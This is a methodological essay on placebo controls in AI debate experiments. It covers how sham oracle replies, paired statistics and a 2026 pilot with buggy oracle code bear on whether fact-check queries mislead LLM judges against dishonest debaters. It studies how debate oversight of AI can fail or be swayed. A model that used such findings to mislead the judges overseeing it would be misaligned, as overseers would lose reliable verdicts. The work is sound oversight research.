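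Two judges can show the same rise in error without being equally easy to sway, because of the factor 1 − 2*e*. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, two queries raised both judges' error by 7.5 points. If the flips had affected right and wrong verdicts alike, *f* would have been 7.8% for the stronger judge, which started at 1.9% error, and 11.9% for the weaker, which started at 18.6%. The bugs in that experiment make it a poor guide to oracles, but the same arithmetic would apply to a sound experiment.

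The assumption that flips occur regardless of the truth may be wrong, since a judge whose right verdicts rest on better reasons might be less likely to change them. If the exchange flips a share *a* of right verdicts and a share *b* of wrong ones, it changes the error rate from *e* to *e* + *a*(1 − *e*) − *be*. With *e* = 20%, *a* = 3% and *b* = 13%, the exchange still flips 5% of all verdicts, but error falls slightly, to 19.8%.

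Hu and Qu's models showed the opposite pattern, switching away from correct answers after reading neutral text at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones. This is partly because the questions were multiple-choice. A model that drops a wrong answer out of four options can choose another wrong one, whereas in a two-sided debate, changing a wrong verdict always makes it right. The simple formula may therefore fit debates better than it fits Hu and Qu's data.

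Even true statements did some harm in their experiment. After reading six statements of the correct answer, the models abandoned 25.7% of the answers they had initially got right, compared with 19.7% after six neutral reminders. The statements supported the answers the models abandoned, so the harm can't have come from misinformation.

An experimenter would estimate *f* by comparing a judge's verdicts on the same debate in two arms, but some verdicts would have changed between runs anyway. Xu and colleagues corrected for this by running each condition twice and subtracting the disagreement within conditions from the disagreement between them. This difference is zero on average if the conditions have no effect on decisions. It can show that a sham changes verdicts beyond chance, but it is not an estimate of *f*.

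### Whether "not addressed" is itself an answer

The reply "not addressed" is a claim about the document, although it sounds neutral. In the island debate the claim is false, because the document describes the strike. A judge who believed it might conclude that the dishonest debater had invented the strike and reach the right verdict for a bad reason. If the judge had asked about the council's vote instead, the same reply would have counted against the honest debater.

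If the oracle is real, a reply of "not addressed" gives the judge some reason to distrust the debater who made the claim, since dishonest debaters presumably make more claims that have no basis in the text. Suppose the real oracle gives this reply to 10% of queries about honest debaters' claims and 20% of those about dishonest debaters' claims. A judge that starts undecided and is equally likely to query either side should then conclude from the reply that there is a two in three chance it queried the dishonest debater. In the sham arm, every query gets this reply, so the judge learns nothing from it but may still turn against whichever debater it asked about.

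A sham oracle that always answers "no" would be worse than one that always answers "not addressed", because it would seem to contradict every claim. In the pilot, one judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and mentioned no dispute, but the judge received "no". The follow-up team later reported on Manifund that the code had converted "not addressed" replies to "no", and this was one of them.

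An alternative is to acknowledge the query but give no result. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) used such a reply to study AI agents that call software tools. When a call fails, the agent's transcript normally keeps both the call and an error message. Gumaan tested six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) and found that this record made them more likely to repeat the failed call. The probability of choosing it from four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

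Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that did not indicate success or failure. By his measure, the presence of the failed call in the transcript accounted for 83% of the effect, and the content of the error message accounted for little. An oracle experiment could likewise use a bare acknowledgement to separate the effect of the query's presence from the effect of the reply's content, because the judge's query stays in the transcript in every arm.

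A real oracle never gives an acknowledgement, so a judge who receives one may realise that something is wrong. "Not addressed" is more believable but can mislead. It seems sensible to run both on a sample of debates and check whether the error rates agree. This advice is untested, though it fits the neurofeedback review's preference for several controls.

### Whether the judge can tell, and whether to tell it

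A judge that recognises a sham may stop trusting the oracle and go back to the arguments. The sham arm would then miss any harm that comes from deferring to a trusted source. Or the judge may become suspicious of the whole task, which adds an effect that the real oracle doesn't have.

How easily a judge can detect a sham that always replies "not addressed" depends on the query budget. One such reply is unremarkable, but if the real oracle gave it 15% of the time, independently, five in a row would occur less than once in 10,000 debates. A random sham can contradict itself when the judge repeats a question, or deny something that both debaters accept. The experimenter can prevent the contradictions by storing each reply and reusing it for the same question. A language model judge starts each debate afresh, but a person who judges many debates will notice patterns across them.

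An experimenter could measure how easily the judge recognises the sham by showing a fresh copy of the judge finished transcripts from both arms and asking which oracle was real. A score near 50% would suggest that the sham is hard to recognise. A high score would be harder to interpret, because a model asked to look for a sham may notice signs it would otherwise have missed. This test is a proposal based on reasoning.

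Neurofeedback studies offer precedents for what to tell the judge. In *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception*, participants received the same instructions in the sham and real conditions, to control for expectations. In *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation*, the researchers rejected a no-feedback control because participants and experimenters would have known who was in it. The researchers instead replayed recordings from people outside the study, partly to make sure both groups made a similar effort.

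By the same logic, the judge should get identical instructions with a real and a sham oracle. If those instructions call the oracle reliable, the experimenter is deceiving the judge in the sham arm. Warning judges in both arms that some replies may be empty avoids the deception, and is the obvious choice with human judges because it lets them consent. But the warning also lowers trust in the real oracle, so the experiment no longer measures how judges behave with a source they fully trust. Warning only the sham judges would mix the effect of the empty replies with the effect of knowing about them. An extra arm that does this could be worth adding, but it can't replace the main sham. These recommendations come from research on people, and whether they suit AI judges is an open question.

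### How a reply changes the next query

The arms are easiest to compare when the judge has one query. If the judge is a language model, researchers can pause it after it writes the query, copy the transcript, and continue each copy with a different reply. The debate and query are then identical in every arm, and the arms first differ in the reply.

With a larger query budget, the arms differ in more than the information the judge receives. A judge told "yes" about the strike may go on to ask about the council's vote, while a judge told "not addressed" may rephrase the question about the strike and use up its budget on that one claim. The two judges then differ in which claims they have singled out, and they may also differ in how many queries they make.

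Gumaan's results suggest that repetition could be a problem, at least in small models. Telling the agents not to repeat a failed call did not make them less likely to repeat it. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6, because a model that always picks its most probable output does the same thing in the same context. The failure messages in those tests gave the agents a reason to try something else, which an empty reply may not do.

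An experimenter could make the judge write all its queries before it sees any reply. This keeps the queries the same in every arm but stops the judge from following up on what it learns, which may be much of the value of a larger budget. The experimenter could also record the queries from the real-oracle arm and replay them with sham replies. The later queries may then make no sense, since the judge wrote them in response to the real replies. Liang and colleagues give a similar warning about their own replays of recorded outputs, which they do not treat as substitutes for fresh runs.

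If the judge queries freely, the sham arm measures everything that follows from empty replies, including wasted queries. That may be the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to give a judge an oracle. The single query with a copied transcript is better for measuring how a particular reply affects a verdict. This choice is also based on reasoning, and running both designs on the same debates could show how much it matters.

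## Calculating the content effect and the judge-side effect

An experiment with all three arms produces three error rates: E0 for debate without an oracle, ES for debate with a sham oracle and ER for debate with a real one. The change in error that comes with the real oracle splits into two parts:

ER − E0 = (ES − E0) + (ER − ES)

ES − E0 estimates the judge-side effect, the change in error due to the exchange itself. ER − ES is the content effect, the change in error when real answers replace the empty ones. A positive number means more errors. The two effects always add up to ER − E0, because ES cancels out.

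The table shows two invented cases, with effects in percentage points.

| | E0 | ES | ER | Total effect | Judge-side effect | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A | 20% | 23% | 18% | −2 | +3 | −5 |
| Case B | 20% | 17% | 17% | −3 | −3 | 0 |

In case A, the real oracle lowers error by only two points because the answers lower it by five and the exchange itself raises it by three. A developer who saw only the two-point gain might decide that it doesn't justify the cost of answering queries, but delivering the same answers in a less disruptive way might recover some of the loss. The real oracle lowers error more in case B, by three points, but empty replies do just as well. The developer could stop paying for answers and still have the judge write queries.

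The content effect and the judge-side effect can also both be harmful. In the 2026 debate experiment, the rises were 3.4 points with real queries and 1.6 points with placebo turns, so the content effect would be +1.8 points.

Because ES appears in both parts, an error in measuring it raises one and lowers the other. If the true ES in case A were 21%, the exchange would account for a loss of one point and the answers for a gain of three, with the total unchanged. It therefore makes sense to do more runs of the sham arm than of either of the others.

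*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports an experiment with three comparable arms, although its judge received a reference text instead of an oracle's replies. The judge, a language model, marked errors in written answers when given no source, the true source, or a placebo source taken from another item of the same task and length. The last two columns are calculated from its results using the formula above.

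| | No source | Placebo source | True source | Placebo minus none | True minus placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of errors found | 60.7% | 76.1% | 92.3% | +15.4 points | +16.2 points |
| False alarms per error-free answer | 12.4 | 20.9 | 7.5 | +8.5 | −13.4 |

Measured by the share of errors found, an irrelevant text provided almost half the benefit of the true source. But it also raised false alarms by 69%. The judge was flagging more text of every kind, and some of the extra flags fell on real errors by chance. This measure makes the calculation unreliable because a judge can score higher just by rejecting more. Using judge error in a two-sided debate with balanced speaking order avoids that problem.

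### The assumption behind the subtraction

The formula is always true, but an experimenter usually also wants to claim that the exchange causes a three-point loss when the oracle is real. That claim requires the exchange to have the same effect with real answers as with empty ones. Drug trials depend on the same assumption. According to *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives*, researchers can't determine how much the medicine itself did if the placebo response differs between the two arms. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* calls this assumption the additive model and notes that all current drug trials use it.

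The assumption fails if real answers override the effect of the exchange. Suppose the exchange raises error from 20% to 23% when the replies are empty. Suppose also that with real answers the judge always gets half of the debates right, and that the answers make no difference to the other half. Error with the real oracle is then half of 23%, or 11.5%. If the judge had received the same information without any exchange, error would have been half of 20%, or 10%. The exchange therefore adds 1.5 points of error when the answers are real, and the sham arm's estimate of 3 points is double the true value. The calculated content effect is 11.5 points, but the information alone would have lowered error by 10.

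In that example, the exchange multiplies error by 1.15 with or without real answers, so the two effects combine as ratios but not as differences. "Drug*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation" makes the general point that two effects can interact on the ratio scale, the difference scale, or both. Reporting both ratios and differences lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the scale.

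Real answers could instead make the exchange more harmful. A judge that receives a clear "yes" may stop working through the arguments, whereas it would return to them after an empty reply. In that case, the sham arm would understate the harm.

The sham may also fail to produce the same exchange, for instance because the judge recognises it as a sham and stops trusting the oracle. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* treats equal placebo effects across arms as a separate assumption from additivity. An experimenter can deal with unequal exchanges by building a more convincing sham, but this does not stop answers from overriding the exchange.

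ES − E0 could be too small if judges know that some replies may be empty. *Interaction between drug and placebo effects* warns of the same problem in ordinary drug trials, where comparing the placebo group with an untreated group may underestimate the placebo effect because patients know they have only an even chance of getting the drug.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gives some evidence that such effects don't simply add. An irrelevant text on its own increased the share of errors the judge found by about 15 percentage points. Mixing the true source with 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents lowered that share by 2 to 5 points. The comparison is rough, since one placebo text is not the same as ten documents, but irrelevant text seems to have helped or hurt the judge depending on what else it had to read.

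A sham that leaks information distorts both parts of the calculation. If the sham in case A leaked enough to provide a fifth of the oracle's five-point benefit, ES would be 22%, and the experimenter would report a harm of two points and a benefit of four. A leak could even produce case B, in which the sham does as well as the real oracle.

*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) describes a similar problem in a dispute over whether scientists publish more after they start using language models. Critics had found a similar pattern with placebo markers, including random flags on papers, and took this as a sign that the rise was an artefact. The paper replies that prolific authors are more likely to pick up a flag of any kind. Real adopters were over-represented among the placebo cases by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5, so the placebo result included part of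 the effect it was supposed to exclude, and its similarity to the treatment result is consistent with a real effect.

### Crossing content with delivery

Medical researchers can test additivity with a balanced placebo design, which *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* describes. They tell half of the participants that they are getting the drug and the other half that they are getting a placebo. Within each half, some participants get the drug and the others get the placebo. Researchers can then compare the four groups to estimate the effect of the drug, the effect of believing one got it, and whether the combined effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the two.

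Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, used this design with 48 healthy volunteers. Each received four painful injections of salt solution into a jaw muscle, along with either a local anaesthetic or a matching placebo. The main hypothesis was that the total effect of treatment is smaller than the sum of the drug effect and the placebo effect. If so, subtracting the whole placebo effect from the total underestimates the drug effect.

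The two factors in an oracle experiment are content (empty replies or real answers) and delivery (for example, conversational turns, or a table that a fresh copy of the judge reads with the debate). The next table continues case A with invented figures for the second delivery method.

| | Empty replies | Real answers | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In turns | 23% | 18% | −5 |
| In a table | 20% | 14% | −6 |
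| Extra error from turns | +3 | +4 | |

Turns add three points of error when the replies are empty and four when the answers are real, so the interaction is 4 − 3 = 1 point. Comparing the content effects gives the same result, since −5 − (−6) = 1. If the interaction were zero, the figure measured with empty replies would also apply to real answers, but here it is one point too low.

The design is useful even when the interaction is small. In case A, error is 20% without an oracle, so an oracle that answers in turns lowers it by two points and one that answers in a table lowers it by six. The three original arms would have shown that the exchange raised error, but not that a table avoids that increase.

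The table is also a form of delivery and may have its own effects, so the two-by-two design compares two deliveries and can't measure the effect of the information without any delivery. The queries must also be the same in all four cells, which the experimenter can ensure by copying the queries and replies from the turns into the table. The judge that reads the table then hasn't chosen the questions, so the extra error from turns includes any effect of a judge's commitment to questions it chose.

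Changing one factor at a time doesn't show whether the factors interact. Hu and Qu, for example, tested their nonexistent option separately from a control that placed the real wrong answer inside a retrieved reference, an unknown web page or a corrupted log. To cross the factors, they would also have had to put the nonexistent option in each of those containers.

### Whether the information could have helped

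When the content effect is close to zero, the oracle's answers may have been poor, or the judge may have been unable to use the facts in any form. The full-document arm, in which the judge reads the debate together with the whole document, helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose the judge in case B also errs 17% of the time in that arm. More facts would not have helped that judge much, so the experiment was a weak test of the oracle. If the error rate in that arm is 5%, the facts were valuable but the oracle's answers did not convey them, perhaps because the judge asked about the wrong claims or had too few queries.

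Judges in this arm should get the document along with the debate, so that the comparison with E0 changes only what the judge can read. Maiorino reports that in the last phase of the follow-up project, judges with the debate and no queries erred on 4.34% of questions. Adding the document lowered this to 2.41%, a drop of about 1.9 points. Error was lower still with the document alone, but using that figure would overstate the available gain, because no oracle can remove the debaters' arguments.

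A judge may do better with an oracle than in the full-document arm, because it may miss a fact in a long text that it would have used in a one-line reply. Even relevant text can make a judge less accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge without a source rated answers to questions more accurately when it couldn't see the questions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong answers, rose by 14.5 points, although the experimenters had predicted a fall.

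### How many debates the comparison needs

Judge-side effects of one or two points are hard to distinguish from chance variation. The most effective remedy is to have the same judge decide the same debates in every arm and compare its verdicts debate by debate, which requires no extra resources. Let *b* be the share of debates that the judge gets right without an oracle and wrong with the sham, and *c* the share it gets wrong without an oracle and right with the sham. Then ES − E0 = *b* − *c*.

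To find the precision, score each debate +1 if the verdict went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 if it stayed the same. The average score is *b* − *c* and the average squared score is *b* + *c*. For *n* independent debates, the variance of the estimated difference is therefore

(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*.

Suppose that 6% of verdicts change, with *b* = 3.8% and *c* = 2.2%, for an effect of 1.6 points. The numerator is 0.0597. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a margin of one point requires about 2,300 pairs of verdicts and would give an interval from 0.6 to 2.6 points. With 318 independent pairs, the number of transcripts in the pilot, the margin would be 2.7 points, and an effect of 1.6 points would be indistinguishable from zero.

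Using different debates in each arm would require far more debates. If error without an oracle is 20%, the same one-point margin would take about 12,700 debates per arm. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for this reason and describes the gain in precision as free.

The usual significance test for paired verdicts, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the two verdicts differ. Albert (2017), in *Biostatistics*, illustrates it with 156 spinal surgery patients, of whom 37 could walk more than 500 metres only after the operation and 20 only before it. The other 99 patients don't affect the test statistic, which is (37 − 20)² / (37 + 20) = 5.07 (*p* = 0.024).

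With accurate judges, very few verdicts may change. If 2% of verdicts in 318 debates change, the comparison depends on about six verdicts, and the simple interval above becomes unreliable. *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021) compares several better intervals for matched pairs. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) prefer the mid-*p* version of the test to the traditional exact version, which is too cautious.

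Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the chance variation between runs, which he calls prediction noise, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. He compared many pairs of models on standard tests and found that prediction noise was usually larger. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise, so smaller differences between models can be detected. On a programming test with 164 problems, the detectable difference fell from about 8 points with a single paired run to between 2 and 4 with averaging.

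Wang studied models answering questions, and debate judges may be more or less consistent than those models. To illustrate the saving from repeated runs, suppose that 6% of verdicts differ between the two arms and 4% differ between two runs of the same arm. Prediction noise then makes up 0.04 of the 0.0597 in the numerator. Running each arm four times cuts that part to 0.01 and reduces the number of debates needed for a one-point margin from 2,300 to about 1,140. The judge has to give about twice as many verdicts in total, so repetition is worthwhile when new debates cost more than new verdicts.

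Making the judge always give its most probable answer also removes most of this noise. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the model under study and can increase the variance between questions, which triples in one of his examples.

### Several debates on the same question

The formula assumes that the debates are independent, but the pilot's 318 transcripts included three for each question. If an oracle reply misleads the judge in one debate about a question, it is likely to do so in the other two, since the debaters draw on the same facts. Adding judges or repeating runs produces more verdicts but no new questions.

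With *m* debates on each question, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between changes in verdict on the same question. If *r* is 0.3 and *m* is 3, the factor is 1.6, so the number of pairs needed rises from 2,300 to 3,680, spread over more than 1,200 questions. If *r* were 1, the second and third debates on each question would add no information, and 318 transcripts would provide only as much information as 106.

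Miller calculated how much allowing for related questions changes the standard error on three standard tests. It became about three times larger on one reading test, DROP, but only 10% larger on another. These figures are for a single model's scores. The correction may be smaller in a paired comparison, because difficulty that affects both arms equally cancels out, but an experimenter can only find out by calculating it from the differences between the arms.

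A common way to estimate how much the effect would vary with another set of questions is to draw questions at random from the experiment, with replacement, keeping all the debates on each question together, then recalculate the effect and repeat this thousands of times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because its paraphrases of a question are not independent, and Maiorino does the same for the second phase of the follow-up project. The method doesn't account for anything shared by all questions about the same document. The pilot's three fictional worlds are too few to estimate how much the effect would differ in a fourth.

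### When the difference is not significant

A non-significant difference between the sham and real arms doesn't show that the answers were worthless. In case B, if the measured content effect were zero with an interval from −4 to +4, the answers could still prevent a fifth or more of the judge's errors. Lukassen and colleagues report accuracy of 47.9% with real explanations and 45.8% with placebo ones. The difference was not significant, but that doesn't prove the two accuracies are equal.

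To claim equivalence, the experimenter has to set a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and show that the true difference is probably smaller. By convention, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely within that margin. If the margin is one point, 6% of verdicts change and there is no true difference, an experiment needs about 5,100 independent pairs for an 80% chance of success. That is more than twice the number needed to estimate the effect to within one point.

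Experimenters should set the equivalence margin before seeing the results, because once they have seen the interval they can always choose a margin that contains it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its bounds in advance. *Sample-Conditional Mixtures of Entropy Estimators for Short Sequences*, which compares statistical methods, discloses that its two-point margin was set after the estimates had been seen. In one comparison, its new method was worse by 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.60. That difference was statistically significant but well within the margin, so a significant result doesn't rule out practical equivalence.

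Often a developer only needs to know that the oracle does no serious harm. A non-inferiority test checks this by testing whether ER could exceed E0 by more than the margin. Judges sometimes return no readable verdict, which leaves some pairs incomplete. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) provides a version of the test for such pairs.

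The interaction in the two-by-two design is even harder to estimate precisely, because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose that 15% of verdicts change when real answers replace empty ones, and that the changes in turns and in the table are unrelated. Measuring the one-point interaction to within a point would then take about 11,300 debates, each judged in all four cells. Finding no interaction in a few hundred debates therefore does not confirm that the content effect and the judge-side effect are additive.

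## The debate experiment that added a placebo oracle

Joey Marcellino worked alone in 2026 on the pilot in which two oracle queries raised each judge's error by 7.5 percentage points. He stopped when his computing budget ran out. Jack Maiorino then joined him with a $10,000 grant. They found that the pilot's oracle had been faulty, repaired it, and had judges decide the same debates again, with a placebo oracle as one of the arms.

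### The pilot

Marcellino had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a page-long description of each of the three fictional worlds. Each description covered a continent with several states, their political systems, their history and some unresolved problems. He specified that each of the 106 debate questions should require several facts to answer and leave some real uncertainty. Each question came with a correct answer, a plausible wrong answer and a suggested argument for the wrong one.

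One question is whether a blockade left a state economically stronger or weaker relative to the rival that imposed it. The correct answer is stronger, because the state learned to smelt iron and was soon producing more of it than it had produced bronze, while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The argument for the wrong answer is that the state lost its tin supply and had to develop an inferior metal at great cost, while the rival kept control of the passes. Every fact in that argument may be true, but the verdict depends on how all the facts weigh against each other, which a judge can't learn from one or two yes-or-no checks.

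Each of the 318 debates had three rounds with one statement per side, and the first speaker was chosen at random. One judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the same model as the debaters and the oracle, and the other was the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The oracle was instructed to answer "no" only if the text contradicted an assertion, to answer "not addressed" only if the text neither supported nor contradicted it, and to reject badly formed questions.

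The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. The numbers in brackets are wrong verdicts, calculated from the percentages.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge | Debates per judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9% (6) | 18.6% (59) | 318 |
| 1 | 8.8% (28) | 21.4% (68) | 318 |
| 2 | 9.4% (30) | 26.1% (83) | 318 |
| 5 | 5.3% (17) | 23.0% (73) | 318 |
| 20 | 0.0% (0) | not run | 39 |

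Marcellino tried 20 queries only with the larger judge because large numbers of queries overflowed the smaller judge's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

With no queries, the larger judge made only six mistakes, so almost any random change in its verdicts would have raised its error. If allowing a single query had flipped about 7% of the verdicts at random, the error would have risen from 1.9% to 8.8%. The pilot's most striking figures are therefore equally consistent with a judge-side effect and with misleading replies.

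The apparent recovery at larger budgets rests on few verdicts. Between two queries and five, the larger judge's mistakes fell by 13 and the smaller judge's by 10. The 0.0% error rate is even weaker evidence, because a judge with a true error rate of 9% would make no mistakes in 39 debates about once in 40 tries, even if the verdicts were independent.

Marcellino examined the debates that each judge got right without queries and wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the oracle falsely contradicted the honest debater. In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, it confirmed something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said. This difference made sense to him because being misled by an irrelevant truth takes both a badly chosen question and a bad inference, and a more capable judge should be less prone to either. He suspected that the false contradictions reflected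 the design of his experiment more than debate itself.

In July 2026, the team reported on Manifund that, in a reanalysis, a small query budget raised error by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 10.2). The update does not list the judges and budgets included in that average. It probably covers only the larger judge, whose mean rise over one and two queries is also 7.2 points, because including the smaller judge would lower the mean to 6.2.

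### Two bugs between judge and oracle

Before extending the pilot, the team audited its code and found the two bugs that led them to withdraw their conclusions about the mechanism. The code recorded every "not addressed" answer as "no" and garbled nearly all of the judges' queries before they reached the oracle.

Suppose the honest debater in the island example says the council voted unanimously to close the school. The document mentions the vote but gives no count. A judge that asks about unanimity should receive "not addressed", which would leave the honest debater's case roughly unchanged. With the bug, that answer is recoded as "no", and the judge concludes that the text contradicts the honest debater.

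The damage depends on how often the oracle would have replied "not addressed", which the updates don't report. If a working oracle answered "yes" 60% of the time, "no" 25% and "not addressed" 15%, the judge would see "no" 40% of the time, and three in eight of those answers would be false contradictions.

A false "no" counts against whichever debater made the claim, so it can hurt either side. In the pilot, it would mostly have hurt the honest debater. The larger judge already favoured that debater in 312 of 318 debates, so a false "no" about an honest claim could have overturned a correct verdict, while one about a dishonest claim would usually have left the verdict unchanged.

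The effect of the garbling is harder to assess, because the update does not describe what the oracle received. A garbled assertion is hard to find in a text, so the oracle may have replied "not addressed" too often, and the code would then have passed that on as "no". The two bugs could therefore have compounded each other. The garbling can't have made the oracle reply "no" to everything, because many of the smaller judge's mistakes followed a "yes", but those replies don't show whether the oracle understood the queries.

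The pilot's "real" oracle therefore gave some false information. This put it between an honest oracle and a deliberately false one, which does not work as a sham. The team said it had corrected the write-ups, but copies of the original account still circulate without a correction notice and present the false contradictions as the oracle's own errors.

A placebo arm in the pilot would not have exposed either bug. Error with the faulty oracle would have been well above error with the placebo, which would have seemed to show that factual answers mislead judges. In a sham comparison, whatever reaches the judge counts as the oracle's content, including the effects of coding mistakes. Only checking the replies against the document can distinguish those effects from the effects of factual answers.

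### Judging the same debates again

The team rebuilt the code and collected 11,330 new verdicts on the 318 transcripts across six arms. Before the repaired code produced any results, they registered their next steps. If the rise in error survived the repair, they would spend most of the grant on testing many combinations of judge and debater. If the placebo accounted for the rise, they would study the effects of deliberation instead. If the rise disappeared, they would publish it as an artefact and work out how much each bug had contributed.

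The Manifund updates list three of the six arms: the repaired oracle, a faithful replay of the bugs, and the placebo oracle. They don't include the other three or the exact wording of the placebo. At least one other arm presumably had no oracle, since the results are increases in error, which have to be measured against a baseline.

The team deliberately put both bugs back for the replay. If they had compared the repaired oracle only with the original pilot, any difference could have come from the bugs or from something else that changed when they rebuilt the code. The replay and repaired arms both ran under the new set-up, so a difference between them can more safely be attributed to the bugs.

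| Comparison | Rise in error, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot with faulty oracle, reanalysed | 7.2 | 4.6 to 10.2 |
| Re-judging, repaired oracle | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.9 |
| Re-judging, placebo turns | 1.6 | not reported |

With the bugs fixed, a few queries still raised error, and the interval excludes zero. The rise was about half of the pilot's, and the team reports that the bugs also accounted for roughly half of the original effect in the replay. "Half" is a loose estimate, because the two rises differ by 3.8 points with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 7.4 if the samples were independent. They come from the same transcripts, so the true interval is probably narrower. The replay arm's error rate would give a better estimate, but the update doesn't include it.

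The recovery at larger budgets did not reproduce, so a developer can't count on avoiding the harm just by allowing more queries, as the pilot had suggested. More queries may still help in some cases. In the project's final phase, with new worlds and mostly stronger judges, error with six queries was back at its no-query level.

### The placebo result

The rise with real queries was 1.8 points larger than the placebo rise, and this difference is the content effect. Going by the point estimates, 47% of the harm appeared without any information from the oracle.

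The same arithmetic gives a rough breakdown of the pilot's 7.2 points: 3.8 from the bugs, 1.6 from the exchange and 1.8 from the repaired oracle's answers. This breakdown assumes that the parts add up and that the re-judging averaged over comparable judges and budgets. Taken at face value, it means that replies account for 5.6 of the 7.2 points. Marcellino was right to suspect the replies, but most of the trouble with them came from bugs in the code.

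The update gives no interval for the placebo effect or for the 1.8 points. The interval for the rise with real queries extends about 2.3 points on either side. If the placebo rise were equally uncertain, its interval would run from −0.7 to 3.9 and include zero. The actual interval may be narrower, because a placebo that changes fewer verdicts gives a more precise estimate.

Whether the 1.8-point difference is distinguishable from zero depends on how strongly the two rises are correlated. Both come from the same debates and presumably subtract the same no-oracle error, so chance variation in the debates or in that baseline would push them in the same direction and partly cancel in the difference. If the two rises were equally uncertain, the interval for the difference would exclude zero only if their correlation were above about 0.7. A correlation that high is possible in a paired design,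 but it can't be confirmed from the published numbers. Those numbers are consistent both with a placebo that did no harm and with one that did as much harm as the real oracle.

More verdicts would have been cheap, since the whole run cost $182.16, or about 1.6 cents per verdict, and an arm of average size cost around $30. But more verdicts would have reduced only the judge's own noise, not the uncertainty from having 106 questions about three worlds.

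The missing wording also matters because it leaves unclear what the placebo was. The July plan refers to a "placebo oracle" and the results to "information-free placebo turns". Both may mean that the judge wrote a query and received an empty reply, or the turns may have been filler that the judge never asked for. If they were filler, the 1.6 points would leave out any effect of the judge committing itself to its own question, and the subtraction would count that effect as an effect of the answers.

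The type of placebo reply could bias the result in either direction. If the judge accepted random replies as true, the 1.8 points would understate the harm from real answers. If the judge recognised the replies as empty and stopped relying on the oracle, the 1.8 points would overstate that harm. It is also unclear from the updates whether there were as many placebo turns as real queries.

Even a reliable content effect of 1.8 points would not mean that true facts mislead judges. The oracle was a language model reading a page of text, and the team gives no figure for its accuracy after the repair. Some of the harm may come from the oracle's mistakes, and some from correct answers to badly chosen questions, the pattern Marcellino saw most often in the smaller judge, although through the faulty channel. In a follow-up test, presenting the same queries and answers as a table in a fresh context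 removed a large share of the harm, so the form of the replies seems to matter as well as their accuracy.

### How the decision rules came out

The team reported the outcome of three rules.

| Rule | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Main rule: a rise in error of at least four points | Indeterminate |
| Attribution of the effect to the bugs | Met by 0.01 points |
| Amended rule, fixed before a later batch of data | Passed, for a smaller follow-up only |

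The main rule, set beforehand, required a rise of at least four points. The estimate of 3.4 falls short, but its interval reaches 5.9, which is presumably why the team called the result indeterminate rather than failed. The rise is clearly above zero but may not be large enough to justify the next step.

The result met the rule about the bugs by only about 0.01 points. If the six arms were equal in size, each had about 1,890 verdicts, and a single verdict would move an arm's error by about 0.05 points, so one different verdict could have reversed the outcome. The team fairly says that the rule "technically fired". The estimate that the bugs contributed roughly half of the effect is the more useful finding, and it does not depend on which side of the threshold the result fell.

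The amendment deserves more caution than the original rules. The team fixed the original rules before any data from the repaired code existed, but says only that it fixed the amendment before "the K=3 data". It does not explain that label on Manifund, though it may refer to three repeated verdicts per case. It is unclear whether the team had already seen earlier results from the repaired code when it wrote the amendment. If it had, it still could not have tailored the rule to the K=3 data, but it could have chosen a rule that the earlier results suggested the experiment would pass.

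The team does not explain in the updates how it scored the placebo branch of the plan. The placebo effect was 1.6 of the 3.4 points, which fits neither of the simple outcomes in the plan, that the placebo explains the rise or that the rise survives on its own. The team ended up both following up on the mechanism and running a smaller set of new debates instead of the full set of judge and debater combinations.

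### Debaters who knew the opponent's case

Re-judging could repair the oracle but not the debates, because every arm used the pilot's transcripts. In those debates, each debater had known the opponent's case in advance.

The sample debate that Marcellino published, about the blockade, seems to show the problem. In the first statement, the honest debater already answers the charge that the state had to develop an inferior substitute at great cost, a charge worded almost the same as the prepared wrong answer. If this was the opening round, the dishonest debater had not yet made that argument.

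Because the transcripts were identical in every arm, this flaw can't by itself explain why error was higher with placebo turns than without them, but it can change the size of the difference. If early rebuttals made the honest case unusually persuasive, they would have helped keep the larger judge's error at 1.9%, leaving many correct verdicts that an exchange could change to wrong ones. However, the dishonest debater had the same advance knowledge and may have used it to prepare for the honest side's best facts. It is unknown which debater gained more.

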